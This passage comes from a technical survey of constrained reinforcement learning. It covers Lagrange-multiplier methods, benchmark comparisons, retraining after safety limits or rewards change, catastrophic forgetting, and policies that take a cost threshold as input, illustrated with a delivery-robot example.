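| 1 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes met the target, but none of the 20 fixed penalty coefficients did. The five smallest step sizes failed because λ grew too slowly to meet the target before training ended. The classifier was 84 per cent accurate at the target. The coefficient that came closest, 2.15, overshot to 75 per cent and left the classifier only 74 per cent accurate.

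Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well find a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. The multiplier ended at about 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs, which suggests searching near that value. The 15 to 0 result therefore depends partly on the spacing of the grid. The width of the usable range is better evidence, because step sizes worked from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of more than 40,000, while a working coefficient has to fall between two neighbouring grid values.

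The adjustment itself adds little training time. In two timing tests, it lengthened a run by 5.2 and 1.6 per cent. But both tests used classifiers trained on fixed data, and the 70 per cent test used all 400 points at every step, so its estimate of the constraint had no sampling noise. A robot's estimates of the constraint come from a limited number of episodes, and its behaviour changes which situations it meets.

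### Benchmark results since 2019

Ray and colleagues ran an early large comparison on such problems in Safety Gym. They added the multiplier update to two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and compared the results with CPO. The figures below are averages over 18 environments, as percentages of PPO's score when trained without regard to cost. "Violation" is the cost above the limit of 25 at the end of training.

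| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

CPO earned far more reward by breaking the limit. On the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by even more than PPO trained without one. This reversed the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and thought their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned safety margin, and that may have hurt CPO. They ran each test with three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, so these 2019 results don't establish how the methods rank today.

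Spoor and colleagues' 2026 study is more thorough. Besides the fixed coefficients, they tested the plain multiplier update and PI control on the same eight tasks, at two cost limits each, with ten runs per case. Their results for average cost come to:

| Method | Cases over the limit, of 16 | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient from the sweep | 7 | 27% |
| Plain update | 4 | 11% |
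| PI control | 7 | 175% |

No method was best in every case, and the best one often changed when only the limit changed. The plain update came closest to meeting the stated limit, and it didn't need a sweep of 25 coefficients beforehand. PI control did worst on a task in which the robot moves to a series of goals, with an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one pair of constants for it, and their K_P of 0.0001 was at least a thousand times smaller than the values Stooke and colleagues used to damp the oscillations. The poor result is therefore probably due more to those constants than to PI control itself. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports that even after considerable tuning, PI control performed about as well as the plain update. This makes the plain update a sensible place to start, with PI control as an alternative if the cost oscillates.

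Spoor and colleagues also found that the same limit can be strict on one task and lenient on another. On a circling task, the return rose steeply until the cost reached about 20 and then flattened. A comparison at a limit of 10 would therefore test something quite different from one at 150. They recommend testing every algorithm at several limits per task, and suggest 20 and 150 for the circling task.

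A single run can exceed the limit even when the average across runs stays below it. On a two-legged running task with a limit of 400, the plain update produced an average cost of 315, with a standard deviation of 191 across runs. If the runs followed a bell curve, about a third of them would exceed the limit.

### Limits on how often something happens

Video-game studios have the same problem, with less at stake. A computer-controlled character should reach its destination without constantly jumping or swinging its view from side to side. Ubisoft, a games company, gives the example of a 10 per cent threshold on jumping, which lets the character jump when necessary but not all the time.

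Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) developed the method behind this example in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Each cost is 1 when the character does a certain thing and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is the maximum share of time steps on which it may do so. Every threshold therefore lies between 0 and 1, and a designer can choose one without first running an unconstrained agent to find typical costs. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the 1s and 0s. Rewarding the behaviour with a bonus instead could lead the character to delay finishing so that it can collect more of the bonus.

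The first experiments used fixed penalties in a small arena. The character had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. Each requirement had seven possible penalty weights. With only the marker requirement, the character met it at all seven weights and performed well at many of them. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49 combinations of weights worked, and with all three requirements, none of 343 did.

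Thresholds didn't solve the problem at first either. With five requirements, a character trained with the Lagrangian method met all of them but never learned to reach its goal, because the multipliers had taken nearly all the weight and left little for the task. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a requirement that the character reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. While the character falls short of that rate, the multiplier for this requirement keeps weight on the task reward. The character then learned to meet all five original requirements and reach its goal. The method also worked with four requirements in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

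Each agent in the penalty search trained for only 3 million steps, fewer than in these successful runs, so some of the 343 failures may be due to short training. But the whole search used about a billion steps, compared with 10 million for each five-requirement run.

Roy and colleagues also tested what happens when a requirement is impossible. They required a character never to touch the ground, then replaced this rule with a feasible one three-quarters of the way through training. Under the plain update, the multiplier kept growing and the character's performance collapsed. When they rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights summed to 1, training remained stable. Ramirez and colleagues consider a runaway multiplier useful because it often indicates that no policy can meet the threshold.

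### From training to deployment

A trained policy is fitted only to the limit it was trained under, unless engineers have built it to take the limit as an input. It may fail to meet even that limit in use, because training adjusts λ using a sample of situations. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, and add that fixed penalties have the same weakness. Measuring the cost during training can also make the result look better than it is. Spoor and colleagues, for example, averaged the cost over the last 5 per cent of each run, which spans dozens of successive policies, whereas a company deploys only one.

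A policy with a moderate average cost can still have very bad episodes. *Saute RL* reported an average cost of 13.7 for a simulated car under PI control, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of 83 or more. An agent trained without any limit had a higher average, 19.9, but its worst 1 per cent started at 68. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, similarly found that a Lagrangian method allowed more unsafe behaviour in simulated aircraft than methods designed to prevent every violation. This is partly because the Lagrangian method was designed to control only an average.

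Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train to a stricter limit than the one they have to meet. For the delivery robot, training to 20 instead of 25 would reduce the expected reward from 82.5 to 80, a small loss for a margin of five unsafe steps. But a margin chosen in simulation covers only the errors someone anticipated. If the robot moves to a district with twice as many pedestrians, its collisions may double, and the multiplier is no longer adjusting to make it slow down. The operator has to keep counting collisions after deployment, and retrain or replace the policy if there are too many.

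## What must be redone when a threshold or goal changes

A robot that behaves exactly as its designers intended may still need more training if the city changes the limit or the company changes what it rewards. *Reoptimisation* is further training to find a good policy after such a change. How much of the earlier work can be reused depends on what changed.

### Moving the floor, then the reward

In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent that moves from the left with probability q has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.8q and an expected safety score of 0.2 − 0.8q. Changing the safety floor changes the best policy:

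| Safety floor | Best probability of staying | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | Infeasible | – |

No policy can reach 0.3, because even an agent that always stays scores only 0.2. The three feasible floors need three different policies, but they all have the same Lagrange multiplier, λ* = 1, because raising safety by one unit lowers reward by one unit. An engineer who looked only at this coefficient would miss that the policy must change with the floor.

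If the designer doubles the reward for moving, from 1 to 2, and keeps the safety scores and the floor of 0, the expected reward becomes 0.2 + 1.6q. The agent was already moving as often as the floor allows, so the best policy is still to stay with probability 0.75.

A fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1.2 gives a very different result. Moving used to add 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to the score, so the agent always stayed. Moving now adds 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so after reoptimisation the agent always moves. Its expected safety falls from 0.2 to −0.6, which breaks the limit even though the safety term is unchanged.

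The constrained answer isn't always this stable. If the agent could take risks in two places, doubling the reward in one would shift the permitted risk to that place. But which policies comply depends only on the costs, the limit and how the agent's actions affect the world, not on the reward. So a deployed policy that met its limit before the reward changed still meets it afterwards, as long as nobody resumes training.

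Even with the Lagrangian method, the agent can break the limit when training resumes. Doubling the reward for moving raises λ* from 1 to 2. Suppose training resumes with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. The agent always moves and falls 0.6 short of the floor, so λ rises by 0.06 per round. The agent breaks the limit for 17 rounds before λ passes 2.

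### Which records remain usable

Many algorithms learn from stored records of earlier steps. If the records list reward and cost separately, a new threshold doesn't affect them, and engineers can apply a new penalty coefficient λ by recombining the two numbers. If the records contain only the penalised reward, engineers usually can't recover the two numbers. For example, a stored total of 60 at λ = 1 could come from an episode with a reward of 80 and 20 unsafe steps, or from one with a reward of 65 and 5 unsafe steps. At λ = 2, the first episode would total 40 and the second 55.

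When a goal changes, engineers must recalculate the rewards for old records, which they can do only if the records contain whatever the new reward depends on. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, observe that training an agent on one metric often reveals others that people also need to maintain. They add that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them, so it makes sense to store raw measurements as well as scores. If a log includes a robot's speed at every step, engineers can work out which steps break a new speed limit. They can't do this if the log records only whether the robot broke the old one.

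Algorithms also store *value estimates*, which predict the total future reward or cost if the agent takes a given action and then follows a given policy. After a threshold change, the reward and cost estimates are still correct for the old policy, because neither total includes the threshold. They go out of date only as the policy changes. A new reward function makes the reward estimates wrong immediately but does not affect the cost estimates. If a single network estimates the penalised reward, any change to the reward or to λ makes its predictions wrong.

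Relabelling can't supply experience the agent never had. An agent that always stayed on the left has no record of the reward for moving. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems, so a careful robot's logs offer little evidence about how it should drive under a looser limit. Tightening the limit can cause the same problem, for instance if the best way to meet the new limit is to use quieter streets the robot has never visited.

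### Between the new limit and the new policy

If the city lowers the delivery robot's limit from 25 unsafe steps per episode to 10, a robot that was using its full allowance will exceed the new limit by 15 steps per episode, or 1,500 steps every 100 episodes, until the operator replaces its policy. Retraining in a simulator adds no unsafe steps on the street, but the deployed robot is no safer until it receives the new policy.

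A safe fallback policy solves this problem. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) considers agents that must, with high probability, never break their limit while learning. It assumes that the agent starts out knowing a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, and knowing that policy's cost. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the goal is instead to bound the total violation.

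For the delivery robot, the cautious style, with 5 unsafe steps per episode, is a suitable fallback. Switching to it during retraining gives up less than 7 units of reward per episode compared with the best mixture of styles under the new limit. An operator who had kept both the cautious and moderate policies wouldn't need to retrain, because using the cautious one in two-thirds of episodes and the moderate one in the rest gives exactly 10 unsafe steps on average. If the city lowered the limit to 4, none of the four styles would comply, and the operator would have to park the robot for at least some episodes.

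### Starting from the old policy

Engineers rarely want to retrain from scratch after a small change. A *warm start* begins training from the old policy, and sometimes from the old value estimates and multiplier too. Whether this saves time depends on how close the old policy is to the best policy for the new threshold or goal.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound that makes this precise. It applies to an algorithm that improves the reward while the agent meets its limits and otherwise reduces a cost that is too high. With exact value estimates, M updates and a learning rate of α, the lost reward and the excess cost are each at most

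2D/(αM) + 4αc²|S||A|/(1 − γ)³

Here c is the largest reward or cost per step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the distance from the starting policy to the new best policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities.

In the two-state example, raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 moves the best probability of staying from 0.75 to 0.875. In the left state, the old policy is at a distance of about 0.05 from the new one, while a policy that tosses a fair coin is at a distance of 0.32. A warm start from the old policy therefore cuts the first term to less than a sixth. But if the floor drops to −0.2 instead, the old policy is at a distance of 0.14, and the coin-tossing policy is already optimal. The worst starting point is a policy that always stays, because its distance from any policy that sometimes moves is infinite. This is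 why Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action some probability.

Their own method is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a system uses earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. After each task, it adjusts the starting policy and learning rate for the next. In an idealised case where each task reveals its best policy, the average loss over T tasks is at most proportional to

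√(log T/T + D*²)/√M

D*² is the average distance from the best shared starting policy to the tasks' best policies. If all the tasks have the same best policy, D* is zero and the bound keeps falling as tasks are added. If their best policies differ, extra tasks eventually stop lowering the bound.

Khattar and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must raise its tip without swinging either link in a prohibited direction. They generated 50 tasks by varying the links' masses, their centres of gravity and the cost thresholds. When the tasks were similar, starting from a policy trained on another task worked about as well as meta-learning. When the tasks varied more, starting from another task's policy earned a high reward but broke both limits, while the meta-learned start satisfied them within the test's five training steps.

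A two-legged runner showed the same pattern when its goal changed. Its target speed varied between tasks, but it always had to keep its head near a set height. When target speeds ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 metres per second, a policy from another task was a good starting point. When they ranged from 0 to 1, such a policy earned a high reward but didn't meet the head-height limit within 10 training steps. The runner is better evidence about changed goals than the Acrobot tasks. Those tasks changed the threshold and the arm's physics together, so they can't show how much harm a new threshold does by itself.

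Warm starts can also make an agent too cautious. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a fixed set of recorded data, then let it keep learning in a simulator, with a cost limit of 20. The agent stayed far below the limit, earned little reward, and did worse than an agent trained from scratch.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, training on fixed data is designed to overestimate the cost of actions missing from the data, because the agent can't try them. The agent kept these estimates, so it still avoided those actions once it could try them. Second, training on fixed data doesn't show which multiplier λ fits the resulting policy, so λ started at the wrong value and adapted slowly.

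Their remedy is to estimate the old policy's future reward and cost again, from separately stored rewards and costs and without the deliberate pessimism, before any further training. They prove that after K passes, the error is at most

√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᴷ × (initial error)

With γ = 0.99, the second term halves every 69 passes. The first term doesn't shrink with more passes. It depends on an approximation error ε, which falls with more data, and on C, which measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. C is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in some state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. The method then adjusts λ with a controller like Stooke and colleagues', but with constants that adapt during training. In the same test, it found a policy with a much higher return in a few updates and stayed within the limit.

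The trouble in this experiment came from changing the training method. Moving a threshold doesn't by itself make value estimates pessimistic, so an engineer who keeps the same method may avoid that problem. The mismatch in λ is harder to avoid, because a new limit or reward can also change λ*.

### When the changes keep coming

A few theorems cover agents whose problem may change in every episode. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) let the rewards, costs, dynamics and thresholds all vary. The agent is told each threshold but must learn the rest from experience. At regular intervals, their algorithm resets the policy to uniformly random choices and discards the old value estimates. It also bases new estimates only on recent episodes, because the problem may have changed since the earlier ones.

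They compare the agent's reward in each episode with that of the best compliant policy for that episode, and add up the differences. They also add up the violations. For problems with finitely many states, if some policy always meets the limit with a known margin, both totals are at most proportional to

M^(2/3) B^(1/3)

where M is the number of episodes and B is the total amount of change, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size and the margin. The average per episode shrinks like M^(−1/3) if B stays the same, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. Halving the safety margin doubles the bound.

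B includes changes in the rewards, costs, dynamics and best policy. A new threshold affects B only by changing the best policy. In the two-state example, raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.25 to B, because the best policy's probabilities of staying and moving each change by 0.125.

Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to a city's robots. The algorithm needs an upper bound on B in advance, and a company can't know how often the council will change its mind. The measure of violation is also a net total, so extra-safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Ding and Lavaei defend this with examples from supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus can make up for a shortage, but a quiet week does not make up for injuring a pedestrian. In the two-state example with a floor of 0, every restart also begins by breaking the limit, because a random policy has an expected safety score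 of −0.2.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter measure that counts only the excess in each episode. If a robot's expected cost is 15 above the limit in one episode and 15 below it in the next, its net violation is zero, but its total under this measure is 15.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, keep the threshold fixed but let everything else vary. One of their algorithms also doesn't need to know B. The algorithm uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one, and they prove that this brings the net violation to zero over a long enough run. Not knowing B slows learning considerably. For problems with finitely many states, halving their bound on the average loss of reward takes 32 times as many episodes if B is known and 512 times as many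 if it isn't.

For a problem with two states, two actions, one step per episode and a safety margin of 0.1, "long enough" means more than 10^40 episodes under the condition in their main theorem for known B. Proofs of this kind often use constants larger than necessary, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. But an operator can't use the theorem to predict how long a robot will take to comply after a change.

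### Forgetting the limit along with the old task

Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This forgetting can affect safety even when the limit stays the same. Ray and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, and two later studies tested it.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, trained simulated robots to run below a fixed speed while losing and regaining legs. Agents trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) mostly kept to the speed limit but forgot how to run well in earlier conditions. Agents trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot less but did not keep to the limit. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each network weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. The penalty is (k/2)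 Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)², where θ_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i is its estimated importance, and k sets the strength of the protection.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extended this to eight algorithms and three test environments, with five random seeds each. In one environment, a two-legged runner was damaged or repaired every million steps. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then repeat the three tasks. Forgetting is the share of the reward gained by learning that the runner has lost by the time it returns to an earlier condition. Cost is summed over training and averaged over tasks.

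| Method | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Weight protection | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Weight protection and a fixed penalty | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

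Adding a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost to weight protection gave the best results on the runner, though it lost some reward. On the arm, no method combined a high success rate with a low cost, and the same penalty cut the success rate from 88 to 14 per cent. Results on the arm also varied widely, and CPO's cost had a standard deviation of about 92,000, larger than its average. Low costs on the runner partly reflect poor running, since a robot that has just lost a leg may be too slow to break the speed limit.

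The most direct evidence about changed goals comes from the arm. CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from closing the tap to pressing the button, although the rule about the mug was the same, and they jumped again when the button task returned. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, so an outdated multiplier can't be the cause. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes. Forgetting explains the second jump better than the first, because at the first the agent had never practised reaching for the button without knocking over the mug.

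Protecting old weights may be counterproductive when a limit tightens, because the new limit forbids some of the protected behaviour. Coursey and colleagues tried giving less protection to weights associated with costly steps. On the runner, this reduced the cost only from 6,423 to 6,293, because weakening the protection of unsafe behaviour gave the agent no incentive to abandon it.

They also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and suggest that it was too weak to work there. But the results match those of weight protection alone to the last reported digit, which suggests the penalty had no effect. That would happen if the training program treated the recorded costs as constants, since adding a constant to a loss doesn't change how the weights update.

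Neither study changed the safety limit, so they don't show how much an agent forgets when the limit changes. Because people change a limit on a known date, an operator can guard against forgetting more simply, by saving the policy trained under each limit and reloading it if that limit returns.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time may also show *loss of plasticity*, meaning it becomes worse at learning anything new. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms. The network may fail to fit the new training data or, as can happen after a warm start, fit the data but do poorly in unfamiliar situations.

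The severity of plasticity loss varies between settings. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, repeated a sequence of 10 tasks for more than 10 billion steps. Learning got worse and more of the network's units became inactive, but plasticity loss was notably smaller than in earlier studies. The paper conjectures that separate output layers for each task helped. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss.

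Much of the evidence for plasticity loss comes from abrupt changes of task, which may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that moving gradually from one task to the next largely prevents the loss. Engineers could likewise tighten a limit gradually, training first at 20 unsafe steps, then at 15 and then at 10. The city's rule can still take effect all at once, as long as the robot on the street uses a safe fallback until the training is done.

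*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists other remedies, including reinitialising underused units, adding new parameters, adjusting the optimiser and adding normalisation layers. They don't always combine well. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resetting parts of the network worked better without layer normalisation. A reset can also erase safe behaviour, so it should be done in a simulator. None of these experiments varied a safety threshold. Changing a limit once leaves the task and surroundings unchanged, so plasticity loss is probably a greater concern for a robot that engineers retrain every month for years.

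### Testing the replacement

A retrained policy is a new policy, so the old one's safety record doesn't apply to it. A good result in one setting isn't enough either. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed properties such as leg length, friction and joint damping in simulated robots with fully trained policies, the policies failed completely in many cases. They also recommend reporting each component of the reward separately. Otherwise a tester could mistake a robot that has almost stopped delivering parcels for one that has learned to deliver them safely.

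Tighter limits require longer tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of episodes contain a serious collision, an operator needs 299 episodes in a row without one. If the city lowers the limit to 0.1 per cent, the operator needs 2,995. Loosening the limit requires no new test if the operator keeps the old policy, because a robot that has passed at 0.1 per cent has also passed at 1 per cent.

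## Policies that take the threshold as an input

An operator with one policy per limit has to retrain, or load a stored policy, whenever the city changes the limit. A *threshold-conditioned policy* is a single policy that takes both the limit d and the state as inputs, so the operator can change the robot's behaviour by entering a new number. But the robot has to behave well at every limit in a range, usually after training at only a few.

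### Two simple methods

The most direct method adds the limit d to the list of sensor readings and trains as usual with a Lagrangian method. If the delivery robot practises with limits of 20, 40 and 60, training covers only three values of the new input, and nothing in it determines what the network does at 30. Each limit also needs its own multiplier. For the delivery robot, λ* is about 1.33 at a limit of 10 and 0.5 at a limit of 40, so a single shared multiplier would be too low for one or too high for the other. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) warns that changing the limit during training can make the multiplier unstable and prevent learning from converging.

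The other simple method trains a separate policy for each limit and blends the outputs of the two nearest. For a limit d and policies trained at d₁ and d₂, the weights are

w₁ = (d₂ − d)/(d₂ − d₁) and w₂ = (d − d₁)/(d₂ − d₁)

At a limit of 30, the policies trained at limits of 20 and 40 each get a weight of one half. At a limit of 10, their weights are 1.5 and −0.5, an extrapolation beyond the trained limits.

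Blending fails because the cost of an average action needn't be the average of the actions' costs. If one policy passes a parked bicycle on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average of their steering commands steers into the bicycle. Yao and colleagues suggest that blending may work for robots with simple dynamics and few controls, and attribute its failures to drones' complicated dynamics.

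Picking one of the two policies at random before each episode avoids the bicycle problem, because the overall expected cost is a weighted average of the policies' expected costs. If the policies for 20 and 40 each meet their own limit, choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected cost of at most 30. But this method can't target limits below 20, because that would require giving one policy a negative probability. The operator also has to accept the randomness, which Szepesvári found hard to persuade people to do.

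### Solving a small problem for each limit

In their paper arguing for adjustable limits, Yao and colleagues proposed a more elaborate form of constraint-conditioned training. Their method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), has three parts.

The first is a way of estimating future reward and cost at limits the agent never practised. CCPO writes each value estimate as a product:

Q(s, a, d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

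Here ψ is a list of M learned features of the state and action, and z is a list of M weights that depend only on the limit. There is one such product for reward and another for cost. At the start of an episode, the delivery robot would need only two features, the number of parcels it can expect to deliver by driving moderately and the number by driving fast. At a limit of 30, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an expected reward of 85. Experience at any limit improves the features, so only the weights have to be guessed for a new limit.

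Next, CCPO works out how the agent should act at each limit. It looks for the action probabilities with the highest expected reward, subject to two conditions: the expected cost must be at most d, and the probabilities must stay within a trust region around the old policy. The solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η)

Only λ and η are unknown, and finding them is a convex problem. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to drive moderately or fast, with the usual rewards of 80 and 95 and costs of 20 and 50, and η is 5. At a cost limit of 25, the solution is λ ≈ 0.77, which lowers the probability of driving fast to 1/6. At a limit of 30, λ ≈ 0.62 and the probability is 1/3. Calculating λ afresh for each limit avoids the overshoot that a slowly drifting λ would cause.

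Finally, CCPO uses supervised learning to train one network to output the calculated probabilities, given a state and a limit. The training set can include limits at which the agent never collected data.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed a limit it hasn't practised:

J_c − d ≤ k · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p)

N is the number of practised limits, K is the largest size of a feature, and k depends on the chosen level of confidence. B and β depend on the polynomial degree p. The bound assumes that the true values factor exactly into features and weights, that each weight is a polynomial of degree p in the limit plus random error with a standard deviation of at most σ, and that the practised limits divide the range evenly. It covers only limits inside that range.

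The polynomial assumption is the most doubtful. The delivery robot's best reward rises in straight segments with corners at 20 and 50, and a low-degree polynomial fits corners badly. An engineer also doesn't know σ before training, so the bound explains why training on more limits should help, but the engineer can't use it to certify a particular robot.

### How CCPO performed

Yao and colleagues used five simulated tasks in which robots run down a corridor or around a circle. They trained every method at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested it at limits from 10 to 70. "Violation" is the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit, counted as zero when cost is within it. The threshold-as-state results are for the version built on soft actor-critic, a standard training algorithm.

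| Task | CCPO: violation | CCPO: reward | Threshold as state: violation | Threshold as state: reward | Blended TRPO policies: violation | Blended TRPO policies: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 711 | 5.32 | 774 | 4.50 | 699 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 406 | 12.18 | 332 | 7.84 | 461 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 631 | 13.24 | 694 | 6.55 | 381 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 459 | 8.66 | 356 | 47.97 | 462 |
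| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 661 | 8.47 | 616 | 0.22 | 630 |

CCPO had much smaller violations than blending on four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run, blending had the smaller violation, 0.22 against CCPO's 3.13, and its reward was less than 5 per cent lower. By Yao and colleagues' rule, which puts safety before reward, blending therefore did better on Ant-Run, although they list it among the tasks that blending can hardly handle.

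Blending policies trained at six limits instead of three reduced the average violation from 16.72 to 12.49 across four tasks, excluding Ant-Run. This was still far higher than CCPO's average of 0.69 with three limits. On Car-Circle, the extra policies increased the violation.

The threshold-as-state method did badly partly because it was trained at only three limits. Yao and colleagues found that its performance varied widely even at those three, and concluded that they were too few for the network to learn to tell the limits apart. In a simulator, an engineer could draw a new limit at random for every episode, so the result counts against this method mainly where training at each limit takes a lot of resources. Agents trained online can learn to respond to a stated budget. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that adapts to new tasks and different budgets from its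 recent experience, without changing its network.

CCPO also started from a different training algorithm than the methods it was compared with, which may account for some of its lead. Tests that removed one part at a time are better evidence of what each part does. On Drone-Circle, removing the factored value estimates raised the violation from 0.32 to 8.67 and cut the reward by a third, while removing the separate solution for each limit raised the violation only to 2.36. On Ball-Circle, removing the factored estimates made almost no difference to safety. CCPO needs more computation than a Lagrangian method because it has to solve the convex problems.

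### Asking for a reward and a cost

A company with years of driving logs may prefer to train on those and avoid risky practice. The *constrained decision transformer*, from Liu and colleagues, trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each recorded action. Its inputs are the recent states and actions, plus the reward and number of unsafe steps that followed in the recorded episode. A log of an episode with 80 parcels and 20 unsafe steps thus becomes an example of how to drive when someone asks for those totals.

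At deployment, the operator chooses a target cost, normally the limit, and a target reward, normally a high one. As the episode goes on, the program subtracts from each target the cost or reward the robot has already accumulated.

The requested reward and cost can conflict. If the operator asks for 90 parcels with 25 unsafe steps, and no recorded episode achieved that, the network might deliver the parcels but exceed the limit, or stay within the limit but deliver fewer. Liu and colleagues address this by adding invented requests to the training data. For each impossible request, they find the recorded episode with the highest reward among those within the requested cost, and relabel it with the requested reward and cost. In this example, they might take a moderate episode with 80 parcels and 20 unsafe steps and relabel it as 90 and 25. The network then learns to drive moderately when the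 operator makes that request.

On five tasks with a cost limit of 10, the full method kept the average cost between 45 and 88 per cent of the limit. Without relabelling, it exceeded the limit on all five. A plain decision transformer with a cost input added also exceeded it on all five, and averaged more than four times the permitted cost. When the experimenters raised the target cost beyond anything in the data, the actual cost levelled off instead of continuing to rise.

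Tests by other groups were less favourable. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the requested cost against the actual cost. The robot exceeded the requested cost on some tasks, stayed far below it on others, and on others did one or the other depending on the setting. *GAS* (2026) reports the same two faults on more complex tasks, with violations at tight limits and too much caution as the limit rises.

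One reason is that the network learns to *match* both numbers. A limit is a ceiling, and a reward is something to maximise, but the training treats them alike. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also shows that the match depends on how often the data contain what the operator asks for. With unlimited data and nearly predictable surroundings, the gap between request and result is at most proportional to

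ρ(1/α + 2)H²

where ρ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, H is the number of steps, and α is the probability that the policy behind the data achieves the requested reward and cost. Asking for a combination found in 1 episode in 100, instead of 1 in 10, makes the bound 8.5 times as large. The combination an operator most wants, high reward at low cost, tends to be rare in the logs.

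### Correcting the training or the request

The same paper's method, RCDT, keeps the two requests and changes the training. It gives more weight to recorded episodes with high reward and costs below a reference level. It also adds two terms to the training objective. One favours actions with high estimated future reward, and the other penalises estimated future cost, with a self-adjusting coefficient. The operator still sets the limit by choosing the target cost at the start of an episode.

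RCDT's average cost was below the limit on 29 of 34 simulated tasks, compared with 23 for the constrained decision transformer. TraC, which needs separate training for every limit, met the limit on 30 but earned less reward on average in all three groups of tasks. Using one policy for several limits therefore doesn't necessarily lead to worse compliance than retraining for each limit.

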